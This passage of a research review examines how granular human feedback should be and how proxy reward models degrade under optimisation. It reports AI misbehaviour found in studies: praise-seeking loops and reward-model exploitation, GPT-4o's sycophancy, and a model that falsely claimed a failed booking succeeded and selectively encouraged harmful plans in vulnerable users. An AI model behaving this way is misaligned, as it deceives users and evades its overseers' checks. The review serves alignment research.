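MONA requires an overseer to approve every step, which works only if people can judge steps reliably and quickly enough. Researchers have collected human judgments as fine as a button press every few seconds and as coarse as one choice between two finished answers. For long written answers, marking specific errors took raters about as long as ranking whole answers and led to somewhat better models. For math, step labels produced a better scorer, but checking answers instead takes no rater time. For images, a single overall rating sometimes worked best.

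### Live reactions to an agent

In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and praises or criticizes it as it acts. According to *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), the agent learns a function $\hat R_H(s,a)$ that predicts the person's reaction to action $a$ in state $s$. The original agent then takes the action with the best predicted reaction and ignores reactions that might come later.

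Ignoring later reactions makes sense if the person judging an action already considers its long-term effects. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) argues that human trainers have a model of these effects, so their reactions reflect more than the action's immediate result. Reactions are also frequent and arrive quickly, although people make mistakes and get tired. MONA relies on its overseer for the same kind of foresight.

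Training this way can be fast. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the video game *Bowling*, after a 10-minute practice session. Every agent ended up playing at least as well as its trainer.

Human reaction time limits how finely people can judge. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made between 6 and 24 decisions before a person's reaction to any one of them arrived. For agents this fast, TAMER divides each reaction among the recent actions, so each reaction applies to a short stretch of behavior.

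### People reward improvement

TAMER assumes that a person reacts to the same action in the same way throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. Participants rated each move from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog crossed the forbidden cells, took a detour around them, or took the shortest allowed route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

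The first step of that round was the same for everyone, but the ratings differed with how each person's dog had behaved earlier. The median rating was 24 among people whose dog had previously crossed the forbidden cells, −23.5 among those whose dog had already been taking the detour, and −18 among those whose dog had been taking the shortest route.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behavior. Suppose the forbidden route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour's advantage is then 6 for a dog that always breaks the rule, 0 for one that always takes the detour, and −4 for one that always takes the shortest route. The fit is imperfect, because people punished the dog that kept taking the detour, even though the detour's advantage was zero.

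*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a method called COACH, which uses the ordinary policy-gradient update but replaces the calculated advantage with a human trainer's feedback. If the trainer does nothing, the feedback is zero and the policy stays the same. The trainer can therefore stop praising a behavior once the agent has learned it.

A wheeled robot trained with COACH learned five behaviors, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. When trained with TAMER, it learned the three simple behaviors but failed to learn the two that built on earlier lessons. One of the researchers trained the robot, so this was more a demonstration than a controlled comparison.

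MacGlashan and colleagues also found that praise could make TAMER unlearn a behavior. They gave the robot a rapid series of rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the researchers rewarded it once for this, it started moving. The single reward was smaller than the earlier series, so it lowered the robot's prediction of how much reward staying still would bring.

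### What goes wrong when reactions are summed

An algorithm that adds up human reactions as if they were ordinary rewards can teach an agent to seek praise. If a trainer praises good moves and otherwise stays silent, the agent can keep collecting praise by repeating a loop of moves, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such loops.

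Feedback that exactly matched the current policy's advantage would avoid this problem, because advantages average to zero over the actions the policy takes in each state. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that a version of COACH converges under such feedback. The algorithm credits earlier actions with later feedback, but this does not bias the result because the later feedback averages to zero.

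However, even perfect advantages become misleading if a trainer stores them and compares totals from different stages of training. Jia and colleagues proved that advantages are safe rewards when they all use one fixed reference policy. People instead compare an agent with its recent behavior, which changes. Suppose an early attempt is worth 5 when the agent usually earns 2, and a later attempt is worth 7 when it usually earns 8. The feedback adds up to about 3 for the early attempt and −1 for the later one, so a reward model trained on these totals would score the worse attempt higher. Trainers can avoid this by using each reaction only to update the policy that prompted it, or by asking people to compare attempts side by side.

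More frequent feedback does not necessarily mean better training. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which an agent deliberately behaved worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The agent got more feedback but performed worse.

### Step labels for school math

A written solution gives people time to examine each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on the steps with feedback on the final answer, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version started from five worked examples and then learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions. At test time, each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

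| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

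Models trained on written solutions had similar final-answer accuracy to models trained on checks of their answers, but less faulty reasoning. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of finer judgment, because a written solution, unlike a check, shows the model what to do. Written solutions also supplied hundreds of tokens of supervision per question, compared with one to four for a final answer.

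The last two rows are a closer test of human step labels. Raters marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and the researchers used these labels to further train the reward model that had been trained on final answers. The improvement was less than one percentage point on each measure, too small to distinguish from noise.

One reason is that the first reward model had already learned to recognize bad steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a faulty step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They caution that this may not carry over to other tasks, since in math faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

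### The 800,000 labels of PRM800K

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 80 times as many step labels and used harder problems. Raters working for OpenAI labeled the steps of each solution positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

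The researchers used these labels to train a reward model based on GPT-4 and tested it by best-of-$N$ selection, in which a separate model writes $N$ solutions and the reward model picks one. With up to 1,860 solutions to choose from, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems. It did better at every $N$ than a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew as $N$ increased. On 234 questions from recent science and math exams, with 100 solutions each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

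The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large step-trained model in place of human raters, which let them label the same solutions in different ways. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every dataset size. This may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found a weaker effect, since a small set of step labels performs about as well as a large set of outcome labels, and the advantage appears when there are many step labels too.

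In the experiment with smaller models, labeling mostly convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions at random. Labeling a solution with an obvious mistake improves the reward model little, while a wrong solution that the model rates highly must contain a step it has misjudged. The most convincing wrong solutions made up 80% of those selected, and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. Retraining the selecting model between rounds was unstable and brought no further gain.

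Lightman and colleagues argue that labeling steps need not take people more work than judging the whole solution, because a rater without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. For the problems in their study, however, a program could check the final answers, so outcome labels took no rater time.

### What changed after PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues tested how well reward models choose among finished solutions but did not train a policy against them. Later training runs by Cheng and colleagues and by Gadetsky and colleagues showed that training is the harder test of a reward model, because policies learned to exploit scorers built on PRM800K.

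The accuracy figures are also out of date. The 500 held-out problems became the MATH-500 test, and small open models trained with outcome rewards have since scored higher on it. For math with checkable answers, developers can now use answer checks or automatically generated step scores instead of paying for human step labels. Human labels are easier to justify when no program can check the result.

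### Marking errors in written answers

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied factual question answering, where an answer can be partly right and partly wrong. Raters marked three kinds of problem in each answer: text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; text that was false or unsupported by the source passages; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each category and used all three to train a small language model.

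For comparison, the same raters ranked four answers to each question by overall quality. Each task took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. Collecting either kind of feedback on the roughly 2,850 training questions therefore took about 285 hours and cost about $4,700.

The model trained on marked errors made fewer factual and relevance errors than the model trained on rankings. On 200 test questions, raters judged its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Its lead in overall quality was smaller, with 30.5% wins, 24.5% losses and 45% ties. This difference, 61 wins to 49 losses, could easily be due to chance.

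The rankings were hard to learn from. A reward model trained on them predicted the raters' choice between two answers only 57.2% of the time, while the one trained to judge completeness chose correctly 70.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overall quality being vague, since raters may disagree about whether a false sentence is worse than a missing fact.

The separate scores also conflicted with one another. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 tokens to 179 because the model copied large parts of the source passages. Removing the factual reward made answers more direct but much less accurate. The trainer therefore has to decide how much each kind of error matters, which raters do implicitly when they rank whole answers.

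Another of their experiments varied when the reward was given but not what it measured. An automatic toxicity scorer, trained on human ratings, provided either one score for the whole text or the change in score after each sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the single score, apart from a constant. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. This fits the earlier account of shaping, because the training algorithm, PPO, relies on a learned estimate of future reward. However, the researchers tuned the two runs separately, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

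### Comments that a model can act on

Raters can also explain what they dislike and leave the rewriting to the model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) showed raters two long answers and asked them to choose the better one, highlight passages they liked or disliked, and select reasons from a list. Raters disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then revised its own answer one disliked passage at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before.

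The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds for just choosing the better one. The extra marks added only 9% to the time because most of the work was reading a difficult question and two long answers.

The researchers compared the resulting models using Elo ratings, which turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into scores on a single scale. In human comparisons, the model trained on step-by-step revisions scored 1634 and the one trained on ordinary choices scored 1465. A gap of 169 points means people should prefer the higher-rated model about 73% of the time, but the confidence interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points.

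Most of this gain did not require training on each small edit. A model trained to prefer the fully revised answer to the original scored 1612, which was not statistically significantly different from 1634. The detailed comments helped mainly by leading to better answers, and it mattered much less whether training used one large improvement or several small ones. The method also depends on the model's ability to carry out the revisions, so the extra 9% of rater time accounts for only part of its benefit.

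### Judging a turn or a whole conversation

The value of a reply in a conversation can depend on what happens next. If a user asks an assistant to fix an invoice page and the assistant responds with a question, a rater who sees only that turn may prefer a direct attempt. But the question may be the better choice if the answer reveals which invoices are wrong. For this reason, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that raters should compare whole conversations.

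The researchers tested the idea in simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, using Google's Gemini Ultra model in place of human raters. One group of teacher models learned from comparisons of single replies and another from comparisons of complete lessons. When both teachers were trained with the same standard RLHF approach, Gemini Ultra preferred the one trained on complete lessons in 82% of comparisons for 3-billion-parameter teachers, but only 55% for 770-million-parameter teachers.

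In another version, the judge compared two replies only after seeing how the lesson continued from each. Training on these judgments still did worse than training on whole lessons. Lang and colleagues suggest that such judgments become outdated as the teacher's later behavior changes. This resembles the changing standard in live feedback, because a judgment of one step depends on the policy that takes the steps after it.

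These results favor coarse feedback when the judge can evaluate the complete conversation. But whole-conversation feedback also rewards early turns for their later effects, which is the incentive MONA removes. A teacher could learn to lower a student's expectations in the first few turns so that the rest of the lesson looks more successful. The experiment did not test for this or provide information about human time or agreement.

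### When one overall rating works better

More detailed ratings can also make a reward model worse. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 generated images that people had rated from 1 to 4. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted scores for particular qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score.

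The direct model predicted people's ratings better, both with the same number of images and with the same estimated budget. Detailed feedback did help in a synthetic experiment where the researchers knew exactly which qualities determined the overall score. A list of qualities can hurt if it omits something people care about, because the scorer must then judge overall quality from incomplete information.

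The detailed scores came from other AI models, so errors in those scores could also explain the result. Collins and colleagues also assumed that rating each quality would cost as much as rating the image overall, so a detailed rating of twelve qualities would cost at least twelve times as much. That assumption is pessimistic for long texts, where reading takes most of the time, but may be more accurate for images that a person can take in at a glance.

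### How well raters agree

Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures below marked "about" are estimates from the published agreement rates, kappas or label frequencies. For choices between two answers, they assume that both answers are equally likely to win.

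| What raters judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The first wrong step in a math solution (Uesato and colleagues) | 92% | 0.92 |
| Whether a solution with the right answer is sound throughout (Uesato and colleagues) | 87% | 0.34 |
| Whether a sentence contains a factual error (Wu and colleagues) | 92% | about 0.8 |
| Whether part of a sentence is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent (Wu and colleagues) | 83% | about 0.7 |
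| Whether an answer is complete (Wu and colleagues) | 85% | about 0.6 |
| Which of two responses is better (*TaP* (2025)) | nearly 80% | about 0.6 |
| Which of two long answers is better (CH-Wang and colleagues) | about 74% | 0.47 |
| Which exact words to highlight (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Negligible | Negligible |

People agreed well on specific questions about a sentence or step, less well on overall quality, and poorly on the exact boundaries of a problem. Wu and colleagues also found poor agreement on boundaries, so they converted the marks into labels for whole sentences or parts of sentences. Low agreement on highlights does not always mean disagreement about quality. Two raters may each notice a different real problem, and CH-Wang and colleagues had not asked raters to mark everything.

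The second row matters most for the argument that people should supervise reasoning. Chance alone would produce about 80% agreement in that row, since most solutions with right answers are sound. Raters could easily find the mistake in a solution with a wrong answer, but they often disagreed when the answer was right and any flaw was subtle. Their disagreement also makes the rates of faulty reasoning less certain. For the model trained on final answers and majority voting, the rate was 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

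These figures come from carefully selected raters, and ordinary users would probably agree less. Uesato and colleagues accepted 21 of 91 candidates and later discarded the training labels of four more. Wu and colleagues chose 15 people after reviewing about 70 qualification tests.

### Benefit per hour of rater time

Only two studies timed both detailed and overall judgments on the same task, and in both, raters marked the text. Wu and colleagues found that detailed feedback led to fewer errors of each kind than overall judgments that took the same time, but to no clear gain in overall quality. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, raters judged about 7.9 pairs of answers an hour with comments and 8.6 without, and the comments led to a model that people preferred. Detailed feedback therefore seems to be a better use of rater time for long answers, although the size of the benefit is uncertain.

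Both studies also suggest that this is because recording the reasons for a judgment takes little extra effort once a person has read an answer closely enough to judge it. Writing a better answer takes much longer. Wu and colleagues cite 15 minutes, compared with six for marking errors. Their model trained on error marks was also more factual and complete than one trained to copy human-written answers to every training question.

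Selecting convincing mistakes in PRM800K may help more than adding detail to the labels, but the benefit is harder to convert into hours of labeling. Labeling 2.6 times fewer solutions would save about 60% of the time if each took equally long to label, but convincing mistakes probably take longer to find. Lightman and colleagues also measured the saving with a model as the labeler.

### Tasks too long for raters to follow

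Most of these studies used tasks that a rater could read in a few minutes, but the software-repair attempts that Chenchen Zhang cites average roughly 100,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than six hours to read one attempt, not counting time spent checking the code.

Length also affects how much extra work detailed feedback takes. A rater has to read all of a long answer even to give an overall judgment, so marking errors along the way adds little work. For the invoice bug, however, a developer can open the repaired page and check a few invoices in minutes. Judging all ten steps would take much longer, and the difference grows with the length of the task. The 9% overhead that CH-Wang and colleagues measured is therefore a poor guide to the extra work of supervising agents in detail.

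Raters could inspect only some steps, but a step that looks reasonable on its own may depend on a mistake made fifty steps earlier. None of these studies measured how many such mistakes raters would miss.

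## Matching human feedback to the quality of the proxy

A single training update can use hundreds of outputs, far more than people can read. Developers therefore ask people to judge a small share of the outputs and use an automatic score for the rest. That share can be smaller if the score closely matches people's judgments and still matches them after training has changed the policy.

### How a few comparisons become a dense reward

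Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip with the better behavior. A reward model learned to predict their choices. It gives each moment $t$ of a clip a reward $\hat r_t$. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the two clips' totals into the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

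$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{\sum_t \hat r^{(1)}_t}}{e^{\sum_t \hat r^{(1)}_t}+e^{\sum_t \hat r^{(2)}_t}}$$

If the rewards add up to 1.5 for the first clip and 0.5 for the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 73%. Fitting the model to many such choices produces a reward for every moment, even though people only compared whole clips. The agent can then train on this dense reward for as long as its developers like.

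People judged less than 1% of the agents' experience. They made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, taking three to five seconds per comparison. On the robot tasks, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, but results on the Atari games varied more. One simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

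Human choices sometimes worked better than the game's own score. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. People preferred clips that showed any progress toward passing one, so their choices acted as reward shaping.

Christiano and colleagues also tested how much behavior to show at once. With single frames, they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even very short clips, and for longer clips their evaluation time grew in proportion to length. The team used the shortest clips for which evaluation time grew this way.

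The most important test for later work changed when the team collected comparisons. They normally collected them throughout training, though less and less often. In one variant, they collected them all at the start, using computer-generated choices based on the true score. On *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the game's reward from early play, and the agent optimized that part.

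### What a good proxy saves

The value of a proxy is easiest to calculate for a developer who only wants to know how good an assistant's answers are on average. People score a random sample of $n$ answers, and the proxy scores that sample and a very large number of other answers. If the sample happens to contain unusually good answers, the proxy's scores will tend to reveal it, and the developer can correct the human average:

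$$\hat\mu=\bar H-b\,\big(\bar P_{\text{sample}}-\bar P_{\text{all}}\big),\qquad b=\rho\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_P}$$

$\bar H$ is the average human score, and the two $\bar P$ terms are average proxy scores. $\sigma$ and $\sigma_P$ are the standard deviations of the human and proxy scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those scores. Suppose people give the sample an average of 6.8 out of 10. The proxy's average score is 7.4 for the sample and 7.0 for all the answers, and $b$ is 0.9. The corrected estimate is $6.8-0.9\times0.4=6.44$.

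Without the proxy, the variance of the estimate would be $\sigma^2/n$. With it, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, $1-\rho^2$ is 0.19, so 19 human labels with the proxy are as useful as 100 without it. The number rises to 51 at a correlation of 0.7 and 75 at 0.5. A proxy that seems moderately good therefore saves much less human time than an excellent one.

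If people score a random sample of the assistant's current answers, a poor proxy makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Using old labels can bias the estimate, because the assistant and its relationship to the proxy may both have changed since people made those labels.

The developer must also estimate the correlation. With 100 labels and roughly bell-shaped scores, the 95% confidence interval for a measured correlation of 0.9 is about 0.85 to 0.93, and for a measured 0.5 it is about 0.34 to 0.63. Even a good proxy can have a low correlation if careful raters often disagree with one another, because no proxy can then closely match any one of them.

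### Why the saving shrinks during training

Measuring an assistant leaves its answers unchanged, while training changes them in whatever direction the proxy rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, begin with a simple case in which the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error. Answers with high proxy scores are then partly better and partly lucky. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the real share of any gain in proxy score is

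$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}=\rho^2$$

When the proxy score and true quality have a correlation of 0.9, a one-point rise in the proxy score corresponds to an average gain of 0.81 points in true quality. At a correlation of 0.5, the average gain is 0.25 points. In this simple case, though, a higher proxy score always means better answers on average.

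Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human labels would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. True quality, as scored by the large model, rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

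They optimized in two ways, with best-of-$n$ selection from the policy's answers and with reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, these curves fit the change in true quality:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves early on, and $\beta$ describes how much the proxy's errors reduce it later. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ doubles the maximum gain, and larger reward models had smaller $\beta$. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

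Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy cannot by themselves explain a decline in true quality. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because training leads the policy to produce answers outside the range the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better in the comparisons people made, so the reward model favors length even when answers are already too long. The correlation measured before training does not apply to these new answers.

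*Direct alignment algorithms* train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve above also fits these algorithms. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers.

### How much more labels help

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, every reward model Gao and colleagues tested did little better than chance, whatever its size. Beyond that point, more comparisons improved all the models. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones gave no benefit.

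Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how quickly the benefit grows. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. An answer that appears in no comparison could be anything, so the policy can expect better than average quality only from answers that do appear. There are at most $2M$ of those in $M$ comparisons. The best of $m$ such answers is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average, which leads to the limit

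$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the trainer allows, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $K$ is too small, the policy cannot use all the information in the labels. If $K$ is much larger than the logarithmic term, further optimization adds nothing in theory and risks exploiting the proxy in practice. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies increasing $K$ by about 0.7, which for best-of-$n$ selection means doubling $n$.

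Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fit much worse. The pattern also roughly held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. They have not tested it with human labels or with policies that are updated by training.

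Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labeling work by 500 but $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. Measurement error, by contrast, halves each time the number of labels quadruples. Therefore, once a reward model works reasonably well, a developer may gain more by having people judge the policy's new outputs than by collecting more comparisons of the old kind.

### Refreshing the labels

Anthropic did this with an early assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a roughly weekly cycle. Crowdworkers talked with the latest models and chose between two replies at each turn. The team added these choices to its data, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and gave the new policy to the crowdworkers. Training tends to make a policy's replies more alike, so the team deployed several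 versions at once to keep the data varied.

To find out whether fresh labels helped, the team trained two policies with the same settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models. The other used the same number of comparisons, split evenly among replies from early models, replies picked by best-of-$n$ selection, and replies from policies in the weekly cycle. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment supports collecting labels on improved outputs, but it does not show whether weekly labeling is better than monthly.

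The final reward model matched people's preferences in 74% of comparisons between early replies, 70% between selected ones, and 67% between replies from the weekly cycle. Part of this drop may reflect that good replies are harder to tell apart. When replies are closer in quality, a proxy can rank them less well even if it is just as accurate about each one. For example, if a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with true quality, and training halves the spread in quality while the proxy's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.72.

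Bai and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against only one of the models. The two models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. This method misses errors that both models share. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether a sudden divergence between two reward models can predict reward hacking.

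The reinforcement-learning curve gives an estimate of how much refreshing should help. If the team retrains the reward model $k$ times at equal distances along the way, Gao and colleagues predict an additional gain of $\beta d\log k$. At the distance where a run with one reward model peaks, four rounds would give about 2.4 times that run's gain. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that each round has the same constants and that the distances add up. It also implies that refreshing does not reduce the random errors reflected in $\alpha$.

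*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a proxy's decline more directly, although with experiment results in place of human judgments. The researchers trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Because testing one proposal could take dozens of GPU-hours, they used a second language model's predictions of each proposal's benefit, based on a list of past experiments, as the reward.

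With a fixed list of 100 experiments, the predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time early in training and 37% of the time at the end, which is worse than guessing. When the team periodically tested the current policy's most highly rated proposals and added the results to the list, accuracy stayed at 61% or above. In one case, the predictor wrongly predicted that a harmful change to an optimizer would help. With the fixed list, that change grew from 30% to 79% of the policy's proposals for one family of models. After the first round of real tests, its share fell to 8%.

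Which proposals the team tested mattered as much as when it tested them. Each policy below used 200 real experiments, and the first 100 were the same for every policy.

| How the team chose the other 100 experiments | Average improvement (thousandths of a bit per byte) |
|---|---|
| At random, before training | 14.8 |
| At random from the policy's current proposals | 10.8 |
| The current proposals with the highest predicted benefit | 17.1 |

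Fresh results from randomly chosen proposals worked worse than old results. Lin and colleagues suggest that random selection can miss the overrated proposals that training is about to reinforce. For human feedback, this suggests labeling a random sample of outputs to measure how good the policy and proxy are, and separately judging the highest-scoring outputs to find and correct the proxy's mistakes. The highest-scoring outputs should not count toward the estimate of average quality because they are not typical.

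Developers can sometimes update a scorer without new human work. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains a model to write critiques and updates the scorer for those critiques at every training iteration. It first adjusts the scorer using the model's current critiques of examples that also have human critiques, then uses the scorer on the remaining examples. This works because a human critique can serve as a reference for many new outputs, whereas a choice between two old answers gives little information about a third.

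### Routing and rubrics

People can also concentrate on the cases where their judgment adds most. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 10,000 comparisons that both people and a language model had labeled. They trained a second model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and model labels, then used the predictions to decide which comparisons people should label and which the language model should label. The chosen mix produced better reward models than either kind of label alone, and the method also worked on three other datasets.

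The comparisons that benefited from human labels included those whose prompts raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex aims. Perhaps a language model labels the simplest prompts well enough, and people struggle with the most complex ones too. Miranda and colleagues measured the quality of reward models on existing data, so their result does not show how the best split between human and model labels changes as a policy learns to exploit the reward model.

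With a rubric, an expert writes a list of criteria for a task once, and a language model checks every attempt against it. For the invoice bug, the list might require a test that reproduces the fault, a corrected date filter, and unchanged totals in the annual report. The expert's effort grows with the number of tasks, not the number of attempts, so rubrics suit tasks where the attempts are too long for people to read in full.

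A rubric can fail because it is incomplete or because the model applies it badly. Clay and colleagues' milestones were a kind of rubric, and one model earned most of the credit without solving the problem. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* describes model judges as hard to calibrate, biased, and sensitive to the rubric they receive. It proposes learning how to combine several judges that use different rubrics. A score from one judge or several is still a proxy, and experts can check it by judging a sample of attempts without seeing the rubric's scores.

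### When users' ratings are the proxy

AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists two sources of error in reward models. The model may generalize badly from the labels, or the labels may be wrong because people missed something. Fresh labels help with bad generalization but not with mistakes that people keep making. The experiments with artificial judges could not reveal such mistakes because the judge's labels were correct by definition.

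A deployed assistant can collect huge numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at almost no cost. The ratings come from real people, but they record quick reactions, which may differ from what the same people would conclude after careful thought.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. OpenAI wrote that May that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Trials with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings, but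 it does show that many users can approve of a worse model while a few careful judges have doubts.

In a more controlled study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one task, a booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

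In an experiment with therapy-like conversations, only some users were set up to reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of all users, the model learned to recognize them from clues about their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

A proxy can correlate very well with careful judgment overall and still be badly wrong for a small group of users. The variance formula does not guard against this, because it concerns average quality. If 2% of users receive harmful answers, a random sample of 19 conversations has a 68% chance of including no harmful answers. A developer would need to sample 149 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

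Adding general safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant then began to talk users out of booking.

The users were artificial, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They also think paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because a user's messages can reveal what that person will reward, while a model usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge it.

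### A rule for good, middling and poor proxies

Together, these results suggest choosing how much human feedback to collect, and what kind, based on how well the proxy correlates with careful human judgment on the policy's current outputs.

| Correlation on current outputs | Use of the proxy | Use of people's time |
|---|---|---|
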